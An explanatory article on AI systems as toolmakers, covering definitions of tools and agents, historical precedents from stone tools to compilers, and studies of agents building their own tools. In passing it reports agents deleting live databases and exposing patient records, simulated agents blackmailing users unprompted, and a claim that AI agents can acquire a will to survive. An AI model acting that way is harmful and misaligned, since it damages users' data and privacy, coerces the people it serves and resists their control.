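# AI as a Toolmaker: Capability Thresholds and Effects on Growth, Work and Innovation

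## What does it mean to say that AI makes tools?

AI toolmaking is the design, building or testing of tools by artificial intelligence systems. Machines have helped people make tools for centuries; lathes, for example, cut screws for other lathes. In the 2020s large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, became good enough at coding to turn a plain description into working software. Software is itself a tool, and some of it is used to make more software, machines and AI. Economists, AI researchers and governments therefore want to know how much toolmaking AI systems now do and whether the process could at some point become self-reinforcing.

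Some of AI's toolmaking can already be counted. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools that give AI systems access to things such as files, websites and payment services. Developers publish these tools in packages. In January 2025, 6% of new packages showed traces of AI help in their first month of code history; by February 2026, 62% did. These traces show that an AI system wrote some of the code, but not who had the idea for the tool. Stein treats tools that AI systems both conceive and build as something for the future.

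### Tools, agents and scaffolds

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Are Tools Anyway?* that biologists and AI engineers use the word "tool" differently. For a biologist, an animal uses a tool when it uses an outside object to change the form, position or condition of another object more efficiently. For an engineer, a language model's tool is a function in an outside program that the model calls by writing the function's name and inputs. Calculators and search engines qualify. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) adopts the engineers' definition and accepts that almost anything then counts as a tool, including a second language model or a question to the user.

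That definition is convenient for building software but too broad for asking who makes tools, because it counts the user as a tool and nobody makes the user. A narrower definition works better here. A tool is an artefact, physical or software, that someone makes or keeps because it helps with a recurring task. A payroll program therefore counts, but a line of code that is run once and not kept doesn't. Toolmaking covers designing, building and testing, and a system may do one of these without the others. Many tools are also what economists call capital goods, things that are produced and then used to produce other things, which is why toolmaking matters in arguments about growth.

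An AI agent is an AI model that acts in steps towards a goal, for example by running code, reading the result and choosing the next step. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses a broader definition that covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat. A language model alone produces only text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cycle. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues writing from there.

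So "the agent ran the program" means that a model and a scaffold ran it together, under permissions that a person or company set. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on this configuration, not on which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop for approval or work through many steps from a single instruction, depending on its settings.

### Four kinds of toolmaking

"AI makes tools" can refer to at least four activities, and the division of labour between people and machines differs in each.

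| Kind of toolmaking | Who chooses the goal? | Who designs? | Who builds? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to a person's order | The person, who also wants a tool as the result | The person or the AI system, depending on how detailed the order is | The AI system | The AI system runs tests; the person finds out in use |
| Building a tool for the system's own use | A person sets the task; the system settles on making a tool for it | The AI system | The AI system | Often only the AI system |
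| Inventing a design nobody had | Usually a person, often by fixing a score to beat | The AI system, within limits that people set | The AI system for software; a workshop or factory for hardware | An automatic test, then experts |
| Building a system that itself makes tools | Usually a company or research group | People and AI systems together | People and AI systems together | People and automatic tests, but the later tools do not exist yet |

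The rows overlap. Novelty depends on what people already knew, so an agent may produce a new design while carrying out a routine request. The column on goals also needs care, because a request can pass through several systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent may write a tool at another agent's request. To find the person whose goal the tool serves, one then has to trace the requests back.

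A hypothetical case shows how the questions apply. An office manager tells an agent to clean up the company's 40,000 customer records by merging duplicates, putting dates in one format and flagging missing addresses. The agent reads a few hundred records and writes a program that merges entries with the same name and address. It runs the program on a copy of the records and finds that the program has merged a father and son who share a name and address. It adds a rule about birth dates, runs the program again, and saves it with a note on how to use it. When new records arrive a month later, the agent runs the saved program.

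The manager set the goal of clean records. Nobody asked for a program, so the system made this tool for its own use, and evidence is needed to show whether agents gain much from such tools. If the manager had asked for "something we can run every month", the same code would have been a tool made to order. The agent designed the program but didn't invent anything, since programmers have matched duplicate records for decades. The model wrote the code, and the scaffold ran it.

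The agent's checking is the weak point in this process. It caught the error with the father and son because they happened to be in the output it read, and it could miss a different kind of mistake, such as a woman who appears under two surnames. A held-out test, which uses cases the tool's maker could not see while making it, would give better evidence. The manager could have a clerk clean 500 entries by hand, keep them from the agent, and compare them with the tool's results. This precaution is reasonable given the incidents Stein lists, in which agents in commercial use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

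Saving the program turned it into a small capital good, because it could be used again after the original task. Suppose the company next asks the agent for a service that writes a new cleaning program for every department's database. The agent would then be building a system that makes tools, and the manager would be two steps removed from the code that alters the records. None of these tools would appear in a public count. Stein concedes that monitoring published tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as needed.

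### The dispute over "tool" and "agent"

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and not just another tool. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to kill someone, he said, but AI is a knife that can decide for itself. He also called it "a knife that can invent new kinds of knives", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He compared leaders who plan to use AI to fight wars to Vortigern, the king of the Britons who, in a partly mythical story, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost the country to them.

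Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already rejected an earlier version of the claim, which Harari made on *The Daily Show*. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), she argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct. In her view, current machines cannot do this, so AI is an advanced tool and should stay under human control. She adds that talking about AI as a rival hands human agency to machines, or more accurately to the people who design and control them.

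Much of this is a disagreement about definitions. The record-cleaning agent is an agent by Russell and Norvig's test but not by Margaryan's, and observing it at work would not settle the matter. Harari's image also combines two abilities that can exist separately, deciding what to cut and making a new knife. The record-cleaning agent made its own tool, but the manager decided what the tool was for, so a system can do a great deal of toolmaking without choosing any ends of its own.

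Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, accepts neither label. In *Just a metatool?*, he proposes that a tool is something an intelligent agent handles to change something else. A dish sponge is a tool by this definition, but a dishwasher is an appliance because the machine organises the washing. Generative AI likewise does the work once the user has asked, so the thing the user handles is the prompt. Dron also compares generative AI to a sheepdog, whose work nobody designs in detail, though a dog has wants of its own and does not normally use tools. He uses the word "metatool" for something that uses tools to do a person's bidding.

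Dron's definition of a tool is hard to apply in some cases. He counts a pen as a tool but not the paper, and the education writer Stephen Downes asks why pen and paper together should not count. By Dron's definition, the saved cleaning program might itself be an appliance, since it does the whole job once started, and so might a lot of other software. A definition based on recurring tasks includes both a sponge and a dishwasher. Dron also claims that people who think of AI as a tool will overrate their own part in the work and expect more predictable results than they get. Whether he is right about this doesn't depend on whether "tool" is the right word, but he offers no measurements.

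David Holtgrave defends describing AI as a tool in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), using a story about a painter who buys a robot. The robot at first fails at anything complicated, but the painter learns how to instruct it and what to expect, and eventually uses it like a brush. Bystanders who don't know how to use the robot still insist that it made the picture. Holtgrave grants that AI can be described as an agent, but thinks people describe it that way when they don't know how to use it. His argument depends on users being able to learn to steer these systems, which he admits is somewhat speculative. Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, is more doubtful of the tool description, arguing that neural networks break with earlier technology because they are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable. Researchers can measure the degree to which a system has these properties, and whether it counts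 as a tool may differ between drawing a line and maintaining a company's database.

Harari also makes factual claims that go well beyond vocabulary, including that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues instead that people set an AI system's purposes from outside and that its results are primarily the product of design decisions, including built-in randomness. Both views have weaknesses. Stein cites simulations in which agents blackmailed their users without being asked to, but a staged scenario is weak evidence that an agent has a will. And nobody at the company that trained the model decided how the cleaning program should treat fathers and sons, so "design decisions" explain little about code that no designer foresaw.

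The choice between "agent" and "tool" is supposed to matter most for responsibility. Rehak says explicitly that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and deploy the systems, a point Margaryan only touches on. But Times Higher Education's *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning* makes almost the same objection to "tool", arguing that people who think of AI as a hammer blame whoever swung it and stop asking about the makers. If both words can divert blame from the same companies, choosing between them will not settle who should be held responsible for the damage.

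*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that people judge an agent-like system differently. Participants rated an "agentic tool" as more of a cause of an outcome than its human user, with mean scores of 67.6 and 56.9. Blame showed no such difference overall, although it varied greatly between two versions of the scenario, so seeing the machine as the cause did not reliably excuse the person. For the company with the cleaned records, the practical questions are what the agent can change without anyone's approval and who can correct it afterwards. Proposals to keep AI a tool are largely about such permissions.

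### What "transformative" can mean

People who expect AI toolmaking to matter often call it transformative, but they mean very different things by the word. Consultants use it for changes in banking. Holden Karnofsky, an early writer on the subject, reserved it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) divides this range of changes into three levels.

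All the levels involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. They differ in breadth (the number of areas of life affected) and extremity (the size of the effect).

"Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one field, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries use them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. One sign of transformative AI would be a rise in productivity across the economy. "Radically transformative" AI would also change the long-run trends in human welfare and progress, which only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

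Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not require human-level intelligence for any of their levels. They also find no agreed example of one technology causing radical change by itself; clusters of inventions seem to have caused it. They suggest that AI might be an exception because it is less a single technology than a method for producing many. Their possible routes to the top level include two forms of toolmaking: systems that automate substantial parts of science, and a cycle in which people and AI services keep improving the AI services.

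A weakness of the scheme is that each level refers to an AI technology's potential to cause change, so a decade of flat productivity would not disprove the claim that AI is transformative in this sense. The levels also need not follow one another. Nuclear weapons did not lead directly to anything broader, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that radical change could arrive without smaller changes first as a warning.

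## What did earlier changes in toolmaking do to human societies?

Forecasts about AI toolmaking often rely on precedents from earlier toolmaking, including stone tools, the tools of animals, nineteenth-century machine tools and the first compilers (programs that translate a programmer's text into instructions a computer can run). These precedents support different forecasts. Stone tools changed very little for more than a million years after they appeared, while compilers changed the programming profession within about a decade. The pace differed mostly because of what else had to be in place for each change to happen.

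### Stone tools

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site west of Lake Turkana in Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, dated them to 700,000 years before the Oldowan, the toolmaking tradition of simple cores and flakes that archaeologists had previously considered the earliest. According to Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya*, the finds include pounding tools, cores from which the makers struck sharp flakes, and platforms on which they pounded the cores. The tools are about half a million years older than the first known fossils of *Homo*, the genus that includes modern humans.

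*Searching for the earliest archaeological record* describes the evidence for toolmaking from 3.3 million years ago as debated and the evidence from about 2.6 million years ago as more conclusive. Harmand's team dug only 19 of the 149 stone pieces it collected out of undisturbed sediment. Sharp flakes alone also don't prove intent. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, found that capuchin monkeys in Brazil make them by accident while cracking nuts. However, Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, estimates from the spacing of known sites, including Lomekwi, that deliberate flaking began about 3.9 million years ago.

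Whichever date is right, little changed for a long time afterwards. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes tools from three layers at Namorotukunan, also in the Turkana Basin, that date from 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago. The region became drier and its climate more variable, yet toolmaking stayed much the same for some 300,000 years, or more than 10,000 generations.

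Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when cumulative culture started. In cumulative culture, each generation learns from earlier ones and adds improvements, until the result is beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. Because nobody can observe how Stone Age people taught each other, the researchers counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool. They compared these counts with a baseline, the number of steps that toolmakers can manage without inherited knowledge, which they estimated from the tools of apes and other primates, flakes that experimenters struck at random, and the efforts of people with no experience of working stone. A toolmaking sequence with many more steps than this baseline suggests that its makers relied on knowledge from their predecessors.

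ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* give the counts:

| Toolmaking | Steps per tool |
|---|---|
| Baseline, without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

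Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

One experiment makes the low baseline more believable. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) tested 28 people, one at a time. Each person got a block of granite, a cobble, a glass hemisphere and a box with a reward behind a door held shut by a rope. Nobody showed or told them how to break stone. Twenty-five of them knew no technique for it, and all 25 worked one out; 22 went on to make a cutting tool and use it without any hint. The two people who knew nothing about stone tools each had a cutting edge in under 25 minutes. The participants had modern brains and had used knives all their lives, so the experiment doesn't show that a hominin could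 have done the same 2.6 million years ago, but it weakens the assumption that the earliest flakes required a teacher.

Hominins may still have learned from one another. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the African record between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago long enough to suggest that stone toolmaking died out. They think hominins passed the skill on, but accept that repeated loss and reinvention could leave the same pattern.

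The figure of 600,000 years is less secure than the long period of slow change before it. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) compared 1,197 collections of tools and dated reliance on cumulative culture to about 2 million years ago. Its baseline came from primates and random flaking. The later paper added human beginners, which would tend to raise the threshold and may explain part of the difference between the two dates. The later result also rests on only 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might go back further without having left a trace.

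A different method gives some support to the later date. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed what kind of teaching each of 103 Stone Age practices would have needed to survive from one generation to the next. They conclude that hominins could explain things to each other openly, perhaps with gestures and speech together, by at least 600,000 years ago. This conclusion depends on their estimates of how hard each practice was to learn, which they acknowledge a modern archaeologist may misjudge.

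If Harmand and colleagues are right about Lomekwi, and Paige and Perreault are right about cumulative culture, toolmaking began 2.7 million years before cumulative culture did. The more conservative date for the first tools and Paige's earlier date for cumulative culture still leave a gap of about 600,000 years, roughly twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. This is strong evidence against the claim that toolmaking was itself the turning point.

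Toolmaking in that period mattered largely through its effects on biology. A review by Key presents evidence that tools and bodies shaped each other. Hominins who cut and pounded their food had less need for large teeth and chewing muscles, and a richer diet could feed a larger brain. Hands that gripped stone well made toolmaking more efficient, and the difficulty of learning to shape stone may have favoured gesture and language. Key says that several of these links are conjecture, and in some cases it is unclear whether the tool or the anatomy came first. If the outline is right, early toolmaking helped to produce the abilities that cumulative culture later required, though this took an extremely long time.

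### Animal tools

Chimpanzees have had as long as hominins to improve their tools. In 1960 Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, strip the leaves from twigs and use the bare twigs to fish termites out of mounds. Many anthropologists had defined humans as the toolmaking animal, and her reports showed that this definition could no longer hold.

New Caledonian crows make hooks and probes from twigs and leaves, and can also use one tool to get another. In an experiment that Alex Taylor and colleagues published in 2007, crows used a short stick to pull a longer one out of a cage, then used the longer one to reach for meat. The short stick was a little like a capital good, since its value lay in the other tool it made available. But the crows only fetched the longer stick rather than making it, and nothing suggests that their descendants will build on what they did.

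Animals learn from each other. Colagè and d'Errico note that insects, birds and mammals even teach, if teaching means any behaviour that helps another animal to learn. It is much less clear that any of them accumulate improvements. *Complexity and technological evolution* cites a review that found the evidence inconclusive for chimpanzees, capuchins, macaques and crows. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes Michael Tomasello and colleagues' argument that human culture has a "ratchet effect", which preserves each improvement until someone adds the next, and that other apes' culture lacks this effect.

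Simple arithmetic shows why it matters that people keep and build on earlier discoveries. Suppose a tool takes ten steps, and an individual has a one-in-ten chance of discovering any particular step in a lifetime. The chance that one individual discovers all ten is one in ten billion. Now suppose a band of thirty keeps every step that any member finds. Someone will discover the next step in almost every generation, and the band will have the whole tool after ten or eleven generations. The example optimistically assumes that each step is useful by itself and that nobody forgets anything, but a band that sometimes lost steps would still do far better than individuals who each started from nothing.

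Humans and chimpanzees differ in how they organize their actions and grip stone, as well as in how they accumulate knowledge. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared chimpanzees' pounding with human stone toolmaking and found that the chimpanzees' actions followed fewer rules, with less nesting of one action inside another. Key adds that humans grip stone with the help of a long thumb and a muscle that bends its tip forcefully, both of which chimpanzees lack. So a chimpanzee society with perfect memory might still have stopped improving its tools, though at a later stage.

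### Machine tools

In a society that already accumulates knowledge, a new way of making tools can have effects within decades. One example is the machine tool, a powered machine that shapes metal, such as a lathe. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a sliding rest held the cutter and a long screw moved it along the work, so the accuracy of the cut depended on the machine instead of the worker's hand. Each good screw could go into another lathe, which could cut more good screws. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, built instruments for very fine measurement and in 1841 proposed a standard screw thread, so that a bolt from one workshop would fit a nut from another.

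In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx discussed Maudslay's slide rest and argued that modern industry acquired a proper technical foundation only when it began "to construct machines by machines". He was writing about the production of machines, which engineers still designed, though people who expect AI to build AI sometimes quote the phrase as a forerunner of their idea. Each new lathe also needed iron, fuel, skilled fitters and a buyer, and there has been no runaway growth in lathes in the more than two centuries that they have been used to make parts for other lathes.

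The economist Nathan Rosenberg explained in 1963 how machine tools spread through American industry between 1840 and 1910. At first, textile mills and gun makers built much of their own machinery. Later, specialised firms could sell machine tools across industries because very different products needed the same few operations, such as turning, drilling, milling and grinding. A solution for one customer was therefore often useful to others.

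Rosenberg traces the universal milling machine to a musket maker's need for drills in the early 1860s. Workers were still filing the drills' spiral grooves by hand, so Brown & Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm, designed a machine to cut them. The machine was good at many other jobs, and makers of sewing machines and locomotives bought it too. In the 1890s, demand from bicycle makers led to better ways of producing ball bearings, which the car industry then adopted. Machine-tool firms preserved solutions and spread them to people who had not invented them, roughly as teaching had done for stone toolmakers.

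All this took most of a century. Steam power, the other great capital good of the period, was also slow to raise economic growth. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt's first patent, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Real wages stagnated in the early Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose, and they began to keep pace only after the middle of the nineteenth century. For better machines to bring broad gains, factories also had to reorganise around them, parts had to fit, and enough industries had to share the same problems. Later, computer-controlled machine tools took over part of the operator's job as well.

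### Compilers and "automatic programming"

The first compilers automated part of writing software. In the early 1950s, programmers mostly wrote instructions in a form close to the computer's numeric code. By 1952, Grace Hopper, a mathematician who worked on the UNIVAC computer, had written A-0, a program that assembled other programs from a library of ready-made pieces. FORTRAN, which John Backus and his team at IBM released in 1957, went further and translated formulas that looked like ordinary algebra into efficient machine code. People in the field called this "automatic programming".

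FORTRAN could save programmers a lot of time. In their 1957 paper, Backus and colleagues describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. The compiler turned its 47 statements into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, not counting debugging. This was one user's estimate, and IBM had a product to promote, but programmers adopted FORTRAN quickly, which suggests that they saw similar gains.

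The United States had at most some thousands of programmers in the mid-1950s and has well over a million software developers today. Compilers contributed to this growth, but so did computers becoming vastly cheaper and moving into offices and homes. When each program cost less to write, more programs were worth writing, and each one still needed somebody to decide what it should do and find out why it didn't do it. The change also depended on having enough spare computing time for translation, and on common languages that let a program move from one manufacturer's machine to another's.

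Compilers are also an early example of software that helps to make itself. Since the 1960s, programmers have often written compilers in the language they translate, so that a compiler can translate its own source text. If someone improves the part that makes translated programs run faster, the compiler can rebuild itself and run faster too. Rebuilding it again normally changes nothing, because the same text produces the same program. The next improvement has to come from someone with a new idea about compilers.

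The publisher Tim O'Reilly sees AI coding as a further step of the same kind. In *Jet Planes for the Mind* (2025), he suggests that the time saved by moving from assembler, a notation close to machine code, to a high-level language may be of the same order as the time saved by moving from handwritten to AI-generated Python. He bases this on his own experience, not on measurements. Even if he is right about the time, the comparison doesn't show whether the work left for people is of the same kind.

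### Where AI fits these cases

AI toolmaking is spreading much faster than machine tools did. The jump Stein counted in AI-assisted tool packages took little more than a year. As with steam, however, adoption by toolmakers is only the first step. Kishtainy notes that computers raised productivity sooner than early steam had, and thinks AI might be quicker still, but in December 2025 he judged its contribution modest. If the slow part is reorganising companies and industries, producing tools more quickly will shorten only part of the delay before productivity rises.

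AI differs most from stone and iron toolmaking in how easily it can be copied. A stone toolmaker had to train a successor, and Brown & Sharpe had to build every milling machine it sold. Programs, including compilers, already cost almost nothing to copy. With AI, the toolmaker is also a program, so a company with one capable coding agent can run thousands if it has enough computers. This removes the difficulty of passing a skill from one person to another, which was probably the main obstacle in the Stone Age.

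Tools that are easy to copy do not necessarily accumulate, though. An agent that writes a new program for every task and then throws it away is closer to the crow than to Maudslay, however clever the program. Improvements build up only if someone or something keeps the useful tools, finds them again when needed, and notices which changes made them worse. The saved program for customer records in the earlier example meets the first condition, but it would also carry its mistakes into every copy, such as treating a woman with two surnames as two people.

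The machine-tool and compiler cases are least like AI on the question of who designs. Vacura orders technology into stages by how it mediates between people and the world, from sticks and hammers through levers and engines to neural networks. At the engine stage, Vacura argues, the machine adds force while a person controls every movement. Maudslay's lathe does not fully fit that description, since its screw guided the cutter. But people using the lathe or the compiler still decided what the product was for and how it should work. The agent that added a rule about birth dates made a small design decision that no person had asked it to make.

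O'Reilly wrote in November 2025 that a human still initiates, evaluates and supervises AI coding. To the extent that this is true, the compiler remains a fair guide to AI's effect on programming jobs. Demand for programmers grew because compilers took over translation and left the design to people. An AI system that also takes over design leaves programmers less to do, so the growth in programming jobs after FORTRAN is weak evidence that AI will have the same effect. The self-compiling compiler is also a limited guide, because it cannot change its own design and so stops improving after a round or two. An AI system that contributes ideas to its successor does not have that particular limit.

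## Do AI agents make useful tools for themselves?

AI agents can make tools that help them, most reliably when they can test the tools by running them. The clearest gains come from small programs, which agents write during a task or from solved examples. Results are much worse when an agent writes instructions in advance for another agent, or tries to build a complete agent from a customer's description.

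### How a model makes a tool

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, described an early method that later researchers still use as a point of comparison. It divides the work between an expensive model, GPT-4, which makes each tool once, and a cheap model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which uses the tool on every later problem of the same kind. The method has four steps:

1. The expensive model sees three solved examples of a task and writes a Python function that solves them. If the function crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again.
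2. The model takes three more solved examples, turns each into a call to the function, and checks the answers.
3. The model wraps the function together with these sample calls, which show how to get from a question in ordinary language to the function's inputs.
4. The cheap model receives the package. For each new question it only has to write the right call.

One of the six test tasks gives clues about the order of five objects and asks which object is where. GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order and keeps the one that fits the clues. GPT-3.5 Turbo then had to translate the clues into inputs, which is much easier than solving the puzzle, and its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.7%. Its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 100% on another task, finding a meeting time that suits everyone. GPT-4's accuracy on the meeting task also rose, from 55.6% to 100%, so the tool helped the stronger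 model that made it as well as the weaker one.

A third model, the dispatcher, matches each new request to a stored tool or, if none fits, has GPT-4 make a new one. The dispatcher picked the right tool about 95% of the time, though it only had to tell six kinds of task apart.

The testing step was limited because the model could rewrite a failed test's call to the function but not the function itself. Error messages helped it correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. Making tools took more ability than using them. On three of the six tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to make a valid tool in any of five attempts, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four out of five attempts on the same tasks.

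Cai and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3.5 Turbo text instead of code. Its accuracy on the ordering puzzle was 36.8% with examples of GPT-4's written reasoning, 66.4% with examples of reasoning written by people, and 79.7% with GPT-4's function. Three years later, much stronger models showed a similar gap between using instructions they wrote and using instructions people wrote.

### When a tool pays for itself

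Making a tool has a fixed cost, and each use saves a little. If a tool costs *F* to make and lowers the cost of each use from *a* to *b*, it breaks even after *F* / (*a* − *b*) uses. Suppose a tool costs $2 to make and lowers the cost of each use from 5 cents to 1 cent. It saves 4 cents per use, so it breaks even after 50 uses, when the total cost is $2.50 with or without it. After 1,000 uses, the total is $12 with the tool and $50 without it.

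This calculation assumes that the first attempt works, that nobody has to check the tool, and that it makes no more mistakes than the method it replaces. Changing these assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

| Assumption | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| The tool works the first time and needs no checking | 50 |
| Only three attempts in five produce a working tool | 84 |
| A person spends 5 dollars' worth of time checking the tool | 175 |
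| The tool makes one extra mistake per 100 uses, costing 1 dollar | 67 |
| The tool makes one extra mistake per 100 uses, costing 4 dollars | Never |

In the last case, mistakes cost an average of 4 cents per use, which cancels the whole saving. Errors matter more than the price of making the tool, because the maker pays that price once, while errors keep costing the user money for as long as the tool is in use. A tool that never saves money can still be worth making if it lets the agent solve problems it would otherwise fail to solve.

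### Tools made during a task

If a coding agent discards its tools after each task, a tool has to be useful enough within that task to justify the effort of making it. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether tools can be that useful. They started with a very simple agent, about 100 lines of code, that could only run commands in a command line. Their only changes were to tell it that it could write its own scripts, give it examples, and remind it after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

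The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent must change a project's code to fix a fault or add a feature. All four models solved more problems when they could make tools:

| Model | Solved without own tools | Solved with own tools | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
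| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved 24 more of the 500 problems and spent about $60 more in total. That is $2.50 for each additional problem, roughly three times what it spent per solved problem before, but much less than a programmer's time would cost.

Many of the tools were simple. One edited files and printed a warning if it could not find the text it was supposed to replace. The standard command reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent may wrongly believe it has fixed a fault. Another tool, specific to a single problem, displayed library catalogue records, which are stored in a format that people can't easily read, so that the agent could see what was in the test files.

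On a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, the agent that made its own tools solved 45.8% of 731 problems using Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of human-written code, including file viewers and editors, solved 43.6% with the same model. The small difference suggests that the agent's own tools were about as good as those people would have written for it.

The tools may not have caused the whole improvement. On a sample of 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with no toolmaking, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned tools, and 76% when it also received a reminder after each step. Yet it made almost as many tools without the reminders (2.9 per problem) as with them (3.3). The reminders may have led to better tools, as Xia and colleagues believe, but they also made the agent stop and review its work, which could also explain the gain. The comparison didn't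 include a version with reminders to reflect but no toolmaking, which would separate these explanations.

Weak models did badly when invited to make tools. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 problems because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. The invitation can therefore hurt performance, since a model that can't make good tools may waste its effort on bad ones.

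### Training a model to make and use tools

Cai and colleagues' method does not train the toolmaker to write tools that the user can use easily. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to both make and use tools. Their system, SMITH, uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by 2026 standards.

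Half of the training consists of making tools. The model sees four solved examples and writes a function plus a short description of its name and inputs. It then receives two separate scores:

- The test score is the share of 16 hidden questions that a recent copy of the model answers correctly by calling the tool, plus 0.5 if the function and its description match in form. Correct answers that don't involve the tool earn nothing.
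- The quality score, normally between 0 and 1, comes from another language model that judges the code and the description. The system halves this score if the two disagree about the inputs, and replaces it with −0.5 if the code contains a syntax error.

In the other half, the model uses tools. It sees each tool's description but not its code, so a vague description leads to failure. A correct answer earns about 1.8 points if the model takes one step and 0.6 if it takes all five allowed steps. The hidden questions are harder than the examples the toolmaker sees, which penalises functions that work only on the easy cases.

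Tam and colleagues tested SMITH on ten kinds of puzzle and calculation that were absent from its training, such as calendar arithmetic and logical syllogisms. It averaged 79.9%. A 30-billion-parameter model without this training, writing its own tools with a version of Cai and colleagues' method, averaged 74.1%. SMITH used about 100 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with 405 for the larger toolmaker and 3,206 for the small model reasoning step by step without tools. Because AI companies usually charge by the token, shorter answers save money on each use, and the break-even calculation depends on that saving.

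The size of SMITH's advantage depends on the comparison. CRAFT, a method that gave the same small model a searchable library of tools without training it, reached 76.5%. SMITH scored 3.4 points higher, but its own repeated tests varied by about 2 points. A test with the 30-billion-parameter model gives stronger evidence that training taught the small model to make better tools. Across 25 tasks, the larger model averaged 76.6% with SMITH's tools and 70.2% with tools it had written itself.

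These tasks suit toolmaking unusually well. Unlike much office work, they have exact answers that a computer can check, and in many cases a single function can complete most of the task.

### Instructions that agents write in advance

Some tools are written instructions rather than programs. Since late 2025, many agents have been able to load "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. A skill might explain how to estimate flood risk with the method US government scientists use. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human-curated skills help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. It also tested three agents with skills they had written themselves beforehand, in place of the human-curated ones.

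| Agent and model | No skills | Human-curated skills | Own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

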